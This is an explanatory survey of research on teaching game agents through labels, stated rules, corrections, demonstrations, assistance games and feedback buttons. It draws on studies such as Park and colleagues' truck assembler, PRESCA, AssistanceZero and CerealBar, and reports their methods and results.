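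2. The agent cannot find a dumper on the table, so it asks "Is there a dumper?" The teacher points to one.
3. The agent stores that object as a positive example and rebuilds its dumper classifier, the component that estimates whether an object is a dumper. A vision network, DINOv2, turns the image of each object into a list of numbers, and a small classifier for each concept separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The large network stays fixed, so one label can take effect at once.
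4. The agent chooses an object for each position in the truck, plans an order of joins that avoids collisions and starts building.
5. It tries to join a wrong part. The teacher interrupts and asks what it was trying to join. If the agent has mistaken one type of cabin for another, the teacher tells it what the object is and what it is not, which gives one positive and one negative example. If the agent has named the parts correctly, the teacher points to a valid part and states the rule that the agent was about to break.
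6. The agent stores the lesson and makes a new plan that takes account of the parts already in place.

The teacher's question in step 5 separates a recognition error from a missing rule, which a bare "no" would not do.

### From a sentence to a planning constraint

When the teacher says "Dump trucks have a dumper", a semantic parser translates the sentence into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties:

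∀*x* ∃*y*. dumpTruck(*x*) → dumper(*y*) ∧ have(*x*, *y*)

For every object *x*, if *x* is a dump truck, there is some *y* that is a dumper and that *x* has. The agent then turns the formula into a constraint for its planner:

violated(*c*) ← dumpTruck(*X*), #count{*Y* : dumper(*Y*), have(*X*, *Y*)} = 0

Constraint *c* is violated if *X* is a dump truck and has no dumpers. The planner uses answer set programming, in which a program describes what a valid solution looks like and a solver searches for one. The new rule is one more line in that program, so it affects the next plan without retraining.

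Other rules restrict every part of a certain kind. "All fenders of fire trucks are red" becomes

∀*x* ∀*y*. fireTruck(*x*) ∧ fender(*y*) ∧ have(*x*, *y*) → red(*y*)

The planner never breaks a rule of this second form, because it can always leave a position empty instead. It can break a rule that requires a part to be present, but this lowers the plan's score. If the planner rejected every truck without a dumper, an agent that failed to recognise the dumper on the table would have no plan. With a partial plan, the agent can build what it understands and ask for the missing part.

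### Why one correction fits many rules

Suppose the agent is about to fit a yellow chassis centre, the middle piece of the frame, to a dump truck, and the teacher points to a red one instead. The teacher's rule is "Coloured parts of a dump truck must not be yellow". But Park and colleagues point out that the same correction would make sense if dump trucks had to have a red chassis centre. The rule might also apply to all trucks. These possibilities agree about the part in question and disagree about the agent's next choices:

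| What the agent concludes | Yellow fender on a dump truck | Green centre on a dump truck | Yellow centre on a fire truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coloured part of a dump truck may be yellow | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A dump truck must have a red centre | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No coloured part of any truck may be yellow | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| On a dump truck, do not use a yellow centre when a red one is available | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

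The last row is a remembered case rather than a general rule, so it is the safest conclusion but will rarely apply again. The agent cannot consider the right rule if it has no concept for one of the rule's terms. For example, an agent that has never encountered a flat chassis centre cannot guess that the teacher objects to flat ones. The teacher can remove most of this ambiguity by stating the rule in one sentence.

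### What stated rules added to labels

To measure the benefit, Park and colleagues compared four teaching strategies with the same planner and vision network:

- **Labels and rules:** the agent learns part names and general statements.
- **Labels and cases:** it learns part names and remembers individual corrections, such as not using a blue cabin of one type when a red cabin of another is available.
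- **Labels only:** it learns part names but stores nothing about which combinations are invalid.
- **Cases without labels:** it remembers corrections but shares no part names with the teacher.

The researchers ran each strategy on 30 datasets of 40 episodes. The domain had 22 part types, 6 truck types and 21 rules. In the first five episodes of each dataset, the task was to build a generic truck, and only the right parts were supplied. After that, new types of truck and part kept appearing, along with distractors, which were parts that would fit but break a rule. The researchers counted five kinds of error: joining incompatible parts, joining parts at the wrong angle, using a distractor, failing to find a needed part, and running out of planning time.

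The agent that received rules made fewer errors over the 40 episodes than any other. Remembering cases gave no reliable advantage over labels alone. The agent without labels did far worse, even though the count left out the extra demonstrations it needed for each new type of truck. The planner used the rules to avoid combinations that the other agents kept trying. Better recognition does not explain the advantage of rules, because all three agents with labels recognised parts about equally well.

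Individual corrections may still be useful, because the agent in this comparison stored each case with every detail and never compared cases to find what they had in common. If it had noticed that the teacher rejected a yellow fender, a yellow cabin and a yellow chassis centre, it might have worked out the rule. The researchers suggest this kind of generalisation as future work.

The researchers also made the task easier than a real game. The simulator gave the agent a perfect outline and position for every object and carried out its movements without error. They taught it colours beforehand. The dialogue followed a fixed protocol, and the teacher's statements were always true. Current multimodal models could probably handle much freer conversation, but they would still have to learn about yellow dump trucks from this teacher.

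### What a teacher implies

The truck assembler grew out of two earlier studies by the same group at the University of Edinburgh. The first, *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2023), taught an agent to tell similar drinking glasses apart. The agent could already recognise stems and bowls fairly well, but it had no concept of brandy or burgundy glasses.

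One example in the paper shows how a rule can settle an uncertain case. From appearance alone, the agent gives a glass a probability of 0.61 of being a brandy glass and 0.62 of being a burgundy glass. It is 90% confident that the glass has a short stem, and the teacher has said that brandy glasses have short stems. The agent turns the teacher's statement into two soft constraints, each with a strength of 0.95. The first penalises a brandy glass without a short stem. The second penalises a short stem on anything that is not a brandy glass, since the agent has no other explanation for a short stem.

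Each belief or constraint that holds in a possible situation multiplies that situation's weight by its odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 0.61 gives odds of 1.56, a probability of 0.90 gives 9, and a probability of 0.95 gives 19. The burgundy estimate does not interact with the other beliefs, which leaves four situations:

| Brandy glass? | Short stem? | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
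| Yes | Yes | 1.56 × 9 × 19 × 19 | 90.0% |
| Yes | No | 1.56 × 19 | 0.5% |
| No | Yes | 9 × 19 | 3.0% |
| No | No | 19 × 19 | 6.4% |

The first two rows add up to about 0.91, so the agent now has a strong reason to call it a brandy glass. The probability for burgundy stays at 0.62 because the teacher has said nothing about burgundy stems.

A person who asks how brandy and burgundy glasses differ, and hears that brandy glasses have short stems, would probably also conclude that burgundy glasses do not. An agent that took the statement literally mistook brandy glasses for burgundy glasses 91% of the time, but made the opposite mistake only 30% of the time. It could rule out brandy for a long-stemmed glass, but had no grounds for ruling out burgundy for a short-stemmed one. When the agent also inferred the implied contrast, these error rates fell to 24% and 19%.

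Park and colleagues scored the agents with mean average precision, which measures how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones on a scale from 0 to 1. With five types of glass and 60 training examples, an agent that received only labels scored 0.426. Literal rules raised the score to 0.582, and the implied contrasts raised it further to 0.681. The researchers also tried having the agent infer that the two glasses are alike in every respect the teacher did not mention. Because this inference can be wrong, the agent checked these guesses against its memory and dropped any that had counterexamples. The added inference gave no clear improvement.

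The teachers in this study were simulated and always listed every relevant difference. A real player might mention only the first difference that comes to mind, so silence about the others would be much weaker evidence that they are irrelevant.

### When a correct rule makes things worse

A true rule can still mislead an agent that does not recognise the parts the rule mentions. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2024) found this in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, when they taught an agent to identify types of toy truck. One version of the agent learned only from the correct names of whole trucks. A second also learned rules about the trucks' parts. A third could also explain its mistakes, and the teacher could correct its explanations.

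If the third agent wrongly identifies a truck as a dump truck, for instance, the teacher asks why, and the agent points to the part it took for a dumper. If the part is something else, the teacher says so, and the agent stores it as a negative example. If the part is a dumper, the agent's reasoning is at fault, because container trucks have dumpers too. The teacher then explains that the two types differ in their cabins.

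The researchers counted mistakes over 120 examples and averaged the results over 30 runs. When each of four truck types had its own kind of load, rules reduced mistakes and explanations reduced them further. In a harder test with five types, the agent also had to distinguish two similar-looking cabins. If it started with poor part recognition, it did worse with rules alone than an agent without rules. Correcting its explanations gave it back a small advantage over that agent. With better initial recognition, rules helped again, and explanations added less because there was less to correct.

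A player who states a rule to a game agent may have to check that the agent can identify what the rule is about. A question such as "which part do you think is the dumper?" would often reveal whether it can.

### Inferring a rule and a colour word together

Stating a rule does not always make it clear. In Appelgren and Lascarides (2020), in *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback*, an agent builds towers from ten coloured blocks without knowing any colour words. When it makes a mistake, the teacher says something like "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks". This could express either of two rules:

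*r*₁: ∀*x*. red(*x*) → ∃*y*. blue(*y*) ∧ on(*x*, *y*)

*r*₂: ∀*y*. blue(*y*) → ∃*x*. red(*x*) ∧ on(*x*, *y*)

Under *r*₁, every red block must sit on a blue one, but a blue block may have anything on top. Under *r*₂, every blue block must have a red one on it, but a red block may sit anywhere.

The correction is evidence about the blocks as well as about the rule. Suppose the agent has just placed block A on block B, and the teacher points at the tower to show that it breaks a rule as it stands. There are two explanations:

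- *r*₁ applies, A is red and B is not blue;
- *r*₂ applies, A is not red and B is blue.

The agent can work out the rule from the colours or the colours from the rule, and partial knowledge also helps. Suppose the agent has learned "red" and is 90% sure that A is not red. It has never heard "blue", so it gives B a 50% chance of being blue. The first explanation then has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the second 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both rules were equally likely beforehand, the agent can now be 90% confident both that *r*₂ is the rule and that B is blue, which gives it a first example of "blue".

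An agent that knows neither word has no reason to prefer either explanation, so it asks whether the block it just placed is red. From either answer, it can work out both the rule and the colours. The teacher may also correct a placement that breaks no rule yet but makes one impossible to satisfy, for example by using up the last blue block that a red one needed. The teacher then points to the block that can no longer be placed correctly.

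An agent learning words from a player needs to treat corrections differently from instructions. "Put a red block on a blue block" implies that the agent can see a red block and a blue block, but "No, that should be a blue block" implies that the block in question is not blue. An agent that treated every word it heard as a description of the scene would learn the wrong meaning of "blue" from the correction.

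Appelgren and Lascarides tested the agent on 50 sets of rules for each of three levels of difficulty, with 50 building problems per set. They compared it with one agent that learned only from the word "no" and the teacher's pointing, and another that learned nothing between problems. The average number of mistakes per set was:

| Rules to learn | No learning | "No" and pointing | Full corrections |
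|---|---|---|---|
| One rule about colour order and one limiting how many blocks of a colour a tower may have | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two rules about colour order | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three rules about colour order | 288 | 126 | 38 |

With two colour-order rules, the agent that learned from full corrections made about 0.5 mistakes per problem, compared with 2 for the agent that received only "no". Although the first agent also had to learn the vocabulary, the corrections still greatly reduced its trial and error.

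The agent could also learn from the teacher's silence by treating it as approval. This helped most when both readings of the same sentence were true rules, cutting the average number of mistakes from 17.7 to 12.8. Understanding the phrase "that is wrong for the same reason" cut the average to 11.8. But silence is harder to interpret in a live game, since the player may be looking at something else.

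Some inferences took too much computation to be practical. When a correction combined a colour-order rule with a limit on the number of blocks, the agent could in principle have learned more by considering the possible colours of every block left on the table. But the program ran out of memory because this meant evaluating roughly 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

The same approach may extend to how an agent performs an action. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023) considers an agent that has to wipe up almonds gently and slowly but marker quickly and firmly. The agent can measure speed and force, but it has to learn which values people call "gentle". When a teacher says "no", the agent has to work out which aspect of the last wipe was wrong.

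The 2020 results all assume that the teacher is always right and corrects the agent as soon as it makes a mistake. A follow-up, *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021), found that an agent could still learn its task when some corrections were wrong.

### Teaching relations and the rules of a game

A label for a relation has to apply to at least two objects. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2012) describes a robot arm that learns words from a human instructor while it moves small objects around a table. Its software, later known as Rosie, runs on Soar, a general framework for modelling how a mind stores and uses knowledge. The agent asks about words it does not know.

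The agent in Mohan, Kirk and Laird's *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (2016) learns a preposition such as "right of" as a combination of simpler spatial facts. Its vision component already measures how two objects line up along each of three axes and how far apart they are, so the agent needs no new kind of perception to learn the word. Since the combination does not include colour or shape, it can apply to any pair of objects.

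Learned relations can then appear in the goals of new tasks. If the instructor says "store the blue cylinder" and the agent does not know "store", it asks what the goal is. The instructor answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. If the agent does not know "in" or "blue", it asks about those first, so the instructor does not have to remember what the agent has already learned.

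After one example, the agent could carry out the task with other objects and from other starting positions. If the pantry was already open, the agent did not open it again. It could do this because it worked out which actions had contributed to the goal and why, and discarded the rest.

The researchers used the same method to teach the agent games. For the 8-Puzzle, in which a player slides tiles around a frame with one empty space, the agent asks which verb describes a legal action, what objects and places the action involves, and what conditions they must meet. The instructor explains that the action is "move" and that the destination must be empty and next to the tile's current location. The agent learns the goal in a similar way. It also learned Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, the Tower of Hanoi and the Toads and Frogs puzzle.

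The instructor did not have to explain how to solve the puzzles, because the agent had a model of what moving an object would do and could search for a solution by simulating legal moves internally. This search works for small puzzles, but in a more complex game the number of possible positions soon becomes too large to search. The agent can also learn only rules that the instructor can express through visible attributes and spatial relations. A rule about bluffing or taking turns fairly would need other concepts. The task-learning tests took place in a simulation of the table, and the instructor gave an appropriate answer to every question.

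### Learning a private concept from labelled game states

Sometimes a player knows what they want the agent to avoid but cannot express it in terms the agent understands. For example, the agent may perceive the game only as images and have no internal variable for "in the storage area". *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that learns such concepts from yes-or-no labels.

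The test used a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, on a grid of 7 × 7 cells. The agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from planks, or it can enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area.

To find examples of the agent in the storage area, PRESCA uses a concept it can already recognize, whether the agent has a broken ladder. The agent can only pick up a broken ladder inside the storage area, so if it has none at one moment and has one at the next, it must have been in the storage area at the first moment. Asking the user to label random game states would take a great many questions, because the agent is outside the storage area in most of them.

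The agent moves at random until it has found 40 such states. PRESCA then takes short random walks from them, since the agent will usually still be in the storage area a few steps later, and asks the user to label the states it reaches. For negative examples, it samples states from the whole game. Once it has 100 positive and 200 negative examples, it trains a classifier and penalizes the agent whenever the classifier detects the storage area. The agent then learns a policy under the new rewards.

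If PRESCA lacks the concept "has a broken ladder" but has one for a later step, such as "has a ladder", it works backwards by first learning to recognise a broken ladder and then using that concept to find the storage area. To ask fewer questions, it has the user draw a box around the relevant part of a few images, then labels other images automatically by searching them for similar patches. These labels are less reliable than the user's, so if they stop leading to useful examples, PRESCA goes back to asking the user.

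| Known concept | Labels | Image patches | Labels without the patch method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a broken ladder | 303 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Has a ladder | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder delivered | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In every condition, the trained agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering the storage area. An agent without the new concept also delivered the ladder every time but always went through the storage area. The researchers ensured this by giving it an extra reward for picking up the broken ladder, so the comparison shows that PRESCA can overcome a strong incentive but doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would ignore a player's wishes.

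PRESCA used 303 labels, close to the 300 examples that the researchers told it to collect. This suggests that it wasted very few questions, but doesn't show that it needed that many. Few players would answer 300 questions to keep an agent out of one room, and the simulated user in the experiment never made a mistake or got bored. The user may also have to explain how the storage area is causally linked to the broken ladder, which requires some understanding of how the game works.

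Soni and colleagues intend the labelling effort for each user to fall as more people use PRESCA. The system adds each learned concept to a shared vocabulary, so a later user can mention the storage area without having to label it. Sharing the concept does not impose the first user's preference on later users, so the next player could use the same classifier to send the agent into the storage area.

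## Learning from what players show and do

Labels and stated rules require the player to answer questions or find the right words, but building an example requires neither. The player in the Facebook researchers' imagined conversation taught "every other" with a single stack of alternating red and white blocks. But a player who builds that stack might mean alternating red and white, alternating any two colours, using as much red as white, or copying this exact stack. An agent that generalises too little will build only in red and white, while one that generalises too much will accept any stack with two colours.

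### What one stack can mean

An agent can weigh these readings with Bayes' rule. It gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability *p*(*h*), then multiplies this by the probability of the demonstration *X* if *h* were true:

*p*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *p*(*X* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

Suppose a hypothesis allows *N* different stacks and the player picks one of them at random. Each allowed stack then has probability 1/*N*, and every other stack has probability 0. A narrow hypothesis allows fewer stacks, so a demonstration that fits it is stronger evidence for it.

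For example, a player who has only red and white blocks builds red, white, red, white, red, white. The agent starts with equal priors for three meanings:

- "Alternate" allows two stacks of six blocks, one starting with red and one with white, so this stack has probability 1/2.
- "Half red" allows 20 stacks, because there are 20 ways to choose which three blocks are red. The probability is 1/20.
- "Any mix" allows 2⁶ = 64 stacks, so the probability is 1/64.

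Dividing each number by their sum gives the bottom row of this table (percentages are rounded). The other rows show the probabilities the agent would assign after a shorter alternating stack.

| Blocks in the stack | Alternate | Half red | Any mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 69% | 23% | 9% |
| 6 | 88% | 9% | 3% |

All three hypotheses allow the stack at every height, so the agent never rules any of them out. It becomes more confident because a player who wanted any mix of colours would rarely produce perfect alternation by chance. The agent can judge whether a new stack counts as "every other" without committing to one hypothesis, by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that allow it. Three red blocks under three white ones would get about 12%, the combined probability of "half red" and "any mix".

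In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) used this principle, which they call the size principle, to explain how people learn words from a few examples. With *n* independent examples, the probability becomes (1/*N*)ⁿ, so the advantage of the narrower hypothesis grows exponentially. They showed 22 adults pictures labelled with invented words and asked them to find other objects with the same name. After one example, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", people chose 76% of the pictures that shared only its everyday category, such as other breeds of dog. The figure was 16% after three Dalmatians and 91% after three different kinds of dog.

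Later experiments have given mixed results on how general this pattern is. *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) found the pattern in children, but it was weaker in those who knew more about the categories and disappeared when the experimenters kept emphasising the new names. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) found it among 511 online participants whether they saw the examples together or one by one. A game agent can use the size principle even if children do not, but it will misread players who don't choose their examples the way the formula assumes.

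The agent's choice of concept depends on its priors as well as on how many stacks each concept allows. "Copy this exact stack" allows only one stack, so the demonstration has a probability of 1 under it, twice its probability under "alternate". If the agent gave every possible set of stacks the same prior, it would always choose this reading and never generalise. Its designers therefore have to give some concepts higher priors than others before the player builds anything.

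### When the player has five colours

Now suppose the player has five colours of block and builds the same red and white stack. "Alternate red and white" still allows two stacks. "Alternate any two colours" allows 5 × 4 = 20, because the bottom block can be any of five colours and the next can be any of the other four. The demonstration has probability 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1/20 under the second, so it favours the first by ten to one. With equal priors, the agent would be 91% sure that "every other" applies only to red and white.

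A taller stack would not help, because at any height above one block the narrow reading allows 2 stacks and the broad reading allows 20. Another red and white stack would raise the odds in favour of the narrow reading to a hundred to one. The player has to either build a second example in different colours, such as blue and yellow, which rules out the narrow reading, or explain that any two colours will do.

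The agent goes wrong here because it assumes the player chose the colours at random from all the allowed pairs, when a real player may have just picked up the nearest blocks. If the agent assumed the player would have used red and white in either case, both hypotheses would give the stack a probability of 1/2, and the agent would learn nothing about which colours are allowed. Designers could instead give the general pattern a prior more than ten times as high, but the agent would then be more likely to misunderstand a player who did want their team's colours.

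Experiments that compare showing with telling suggest why a player might want to do both. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that demonstrations worked reliably even when teacher and learner saw different things, but that successful messages were more precise. Many teachers immediately mentioned the most valuable objects in their messages but explained which ones were worthless much later or not at all. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), simulated agents taught better by demonstration on easy tasks and by language on hard ones. The teacher of the truck-building agent used both, demonstrating how to join the parts and stating the rules for choosing them.

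### Acting out a character's behaviour

A player can also demonstrate how to behave in a situation, which is harder to capture than the shape of a stack. Tahmasbi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration of MANA*, describe a Minecraft modification that lets a developer take over the body of a computer-controlled character and act out what it should do. The system works in three stages:

1. While the developer moves, fights, builds and talks as the character, the system logs each action along with the type, direction and distance of nearby creatures, objects and characters. In one test it made an entry every 20 game ticks, or about once a second.
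2. When the developer leaves the body, a large language model reads the log and writes a profile. This contains a description of the character's personality and a set of goals, with rules about when to attack, ignore something or build.
3. The character then acts by itself. At each moment, the system combines the profile with the character's current surroundings to choose what it does and says.

The researchers tried this with two characters, spending roughly two minutes on each. A developer played Fletcher as a thrill-seeker who attacked monsters on sight, and the character later hunted them and chatted in similar slang. The developer played Farmer as a coward who built a shelter at night and stayed inside. Farmer later returned to the shelter each night and refused a player's invitation to come out and play football. In another test, the developer had Fletcher hunt pigs without speaking.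 When someone later asked whether the character was vegan, it said no, because it hunted.

The language model in MANA also has to choose between narrow and broad readings. It stored Farmer's shelter literally, recording each block's material and relative position and the shelter's coordinates in the world. But it also inferred a broader rule, that Farmer should ignore even a friendly villager who approaches during a crisis. The developer may have meant that, or may just have been busy building. The stored rules are at least readable, so a developer could find this one and change it.

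Tahmasbi and colleagues judged the behaviour consistent and believable in new situations. They supported this with examples rather than success rates, and did not compare MANA with written instructions or another system. The teachers were developers, who presumably knew what the system recorded and could plan their performance around it. Ordinary players might need longer, or include accidental behaviour that the model learns as part of the personality.

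### Teaching on purpose and just playing

Players mostly play rather than teach, and people act differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, either to complete the task or to show someone else how it worked. Those showing the task visited a wider variety of safe tiles and returned to earlier tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing it. These detours can help a learner see which tiles are safe, but an agent that assumed every step was part of the best route would instead learn that revisiting tiles was useful.

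Learners also consider the source of an example. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated an experiment in which people generalised more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen the example. They found the same effect, but it was smaller than in the original study. A game agent similarly needs some idea of whether a player built the red and white stack to teach it something or just as part of a house.

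### Inferring a goal from ordinary play

Researchers often model help during ordinary play as an assistance game, in which the player and the assistant share a goal but only the player knows what it is. Let θ stand for that goal, such as the plan of a house. At each step *t*, the game is in state *s*, the player takes action *a*ᴴ, and the assistant takes action *a*ᴿ. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The assistant tries to maximise

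*J* = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ)],

which is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting less if γ is below 1. Since it cannot see θ, it has to choose its actions from the history of what both of them have done. The player's actions therefore both advance the goal and give the assistant evidence about it. The reward depends on the actual goal, so the assistant gains nothing by merely convincing the player that it helped.

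The assistant also has to decide when to act on its guess about the player's goal. In the block-assembly task in *MindZero* (2026), an assistant that identifies the goal late has little left to contribute, while one that commits too early may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a much larger problem than earlier researchers had attempted. In its version of Minecraft, a player builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine types of block. Only the player sees the plan, which appears as a transparent overlay. The plans come from houses that people built for the *CraftAssist* project. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, whereas this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Most of the possible block arrangements look nothing like a house, so an assistant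 that has learned what houses look like can still make useful guesses about the plan.

A correct block placement or removal earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point. If the assistant thinks that a certain block belongs in a cell with probability *p*, placing it has an expected immediate reward of

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

A block the assistant is 70% sure about gains 0.4 points on average, and one it is 40% sure about loses 0.2. The assistant should therefore start with predictable work, such as digging out a foundation the player has outlined, and leave the decorations until it knows more.

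### How AssistanceZero learned to help

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behavior according to the rewards it receives. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, it lost points because most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the reward it shared with the player also varied with what the player did. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and the training, the best version built only about 7% of the house.

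AssistanceZero separates guessing the player's goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network estimates how promising each action is, how well the game is going, which block belongs in each cell, and what the player will do next. The search uses the last two estimates to simulate possible futures and estimate their rewards. As the player builds, the predictions about each cell change, and so do the actions that look worthwhile.

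Training took far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and an experienced Minecraft player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions. A model that only imitated these people made small errors that accumulated, and it completed 41% of a house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80%. Models trained only to earn rewards finished almost the whole house in that time but predicted human actions badly. A model that combined imitation with search completed 75% and predicted human actions fairly well, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

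They compared this assistant with two alternatives. One predicted the player's next action and took it when confident, much as autocomplete does. They then trained that model further to imitate the human assistant from the recordings. The results with the simulated player were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the player | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
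| None | 90.0% | 245 | Not applicable |
| Predicts the player's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

After a practice run, sixteen people built a house once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an imitation-trained assistant, and an expert human. The order varied, and they did not know which assistant they had. They placed or removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Several liked how AssistanceZero handled corrections. Once, it built the walls too tall, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

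The assistant had learned to respond this way before it played with any of these people, and its training did not continue after release. It inferred the wall height from the history of the current game, so a player who always wants low walls would presumably have to correct it again in the next house.

### When the assistant cannot take a hint

A simpler assistant may ignore a correction even when the player acts perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example that starts from a stack of two blocks. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The player places a block, then the assistant places one.

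Suppose the player wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. An assistant that reads the action literally reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. If it gave the wide shape a prior probability *b*, its new probability is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

With *b* = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the assistant places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the player places a block on top instead, they also get the tall shape. Whenever *b* is below 1/3, the player cannot get the wide shape.

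An assistant can avoid this by using the kind of pragmatic reasoning that SHRDLURN used for "remove cyan". A player who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear just as easily by placing a block on top, so placing it at the side suggests the wide shape. If the player reasons this way too, the assistant can identify the goal from one action, whatever its prior.

Other researchers have objected that pragmatic assistants depend too much on people acting as teachers. A player who wants the tall shape may place the side block first without meaning it as a signal, and the assistant would then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such an assistant still gives the player more control, because the player can get either shape. Their evidence is a proof and this small example, so it is still unclear how often real players would benefit.

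### Learning from one house to the next

BlockAssist, a public demonstration based on AssistanceZero, was designed to keep learning from its users. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant started with only basic knowledge of the game's commands, and the system used a recording of each completed session to train an updated model. Training ran on the player's computer, and players could then upload their models to a public site. The announcement said every block would make the assistant smarter but gave no measurements. Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)* now describes the project as "sunset" and no longer maintained.

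Some theory exists for this longer kind of learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person and an assistant who interact *T* times. Its algorithms guarantee that the pair's total shortfall, measured against about 63% of the best possible joint score, grows roughly as *T*³ᐟ⁴ at most, so the average shortfall per interaction shrinks towards zero. But the guarantee applies when the person also follows a suitable learning algorithm, which players may not do.

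### Learning from how people follow instructions

The agent can also give the instructions and learn from what people do with them. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) tested this in CerealBar, a game in which two partners walk around a landscape collecting sets of cards. The agent plans which cards each partner should collect and writes an instruction for the human, who sees only the instruction and the view ahead. Afterwards, the human says whether they could follow the instruction correctly and whether it was well written.

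Suppose the agent wants its partner to collect a yellow triangle but writes "get the yellow star". The partner collects the star and reports that everything was correct. The instruction failed, but it is a perfectly good description of what the partner did. Kojima and colleagues made use of such cases with three rules:

- If either answer is no, the instruction becomes a negative example for the agent's plan.
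- If both answers are yes, it becomes a positive example for the route the person actually took.
- If the person also did what the agent had planned, it becomes a positive example for the plan as well.

Training pushes the probability of negative examples towards zero, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so a few bad sentences could dominate all the other examples. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied each negative example's effect by the sentence's current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. The example then matters less as the agent becomes less likely to repeat the sentence. Without this adjustment, the system was largely unusable.

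The agent began with 7,147 examples from games between people, then went through 14 rounds of play and retraining, giving people 27,031 instructions over 1,445 games. The share of instructions that led people to complete the intended task rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. For plans with three cards, it rose from 1.6% to 32.9%. The researchers brought back the original model in the last round to check whether people had just become better at the game. It scored 45.1%, almost the same as at the start, so the improvement came from the agent. In a shorter experiment, a version that ignored people's answers and learned only from whether they completed the task improved by a similar amount, although people less often felt they had followed its instructions correctly.

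The agent's vocabulary shrank over the rounds, and it increasingly left out landmarks that people needed to find a card. The share of faulty instructions fell from 68.5% to 26.8%, but instructions with too little detail rose from roughly 5% of the total to 7%. Kojima and colleagues suggest that people may have made up for the missing details by exploring. If they found the card anyway, the vague instruction became a positive training example. The agent's own sentences also made up a growing part of its training data, which may have reinforced the words it already used most.

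## Learning from approval and disapproval during play

In the CerealBar study by Kojima and colleagues, the agent wrote the instructions and people followed them. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) reversed the roles. A human leader types an instruction such as "turn left and get the green card", and the agent carries it out while the leader watches. The pair scores a point for each set of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. While the agent moves, the leader can press one button to approve and another to disapprove, at any time and as often as they like. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, but the agent has to work out which movement the leader was responding to.

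### Praise, scolding and the virtual dog

The method grew out of attempts to train software agents the way people train animals. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the agent learns to predict how a person will rate each action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. It does not plan ahead, because a person who approves of an action has presumably already considered its consequences.

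*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's ratings of an action depend on what the agent did before, contrary to TAMER's assumption. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. The researchers scripted the dog so that everyone rated the same first step of a route that avoided the green squares but took a detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the step's average rating was 9.8 among people who had previously seen the dog walk straight through the green squares, −18.3 among those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route.

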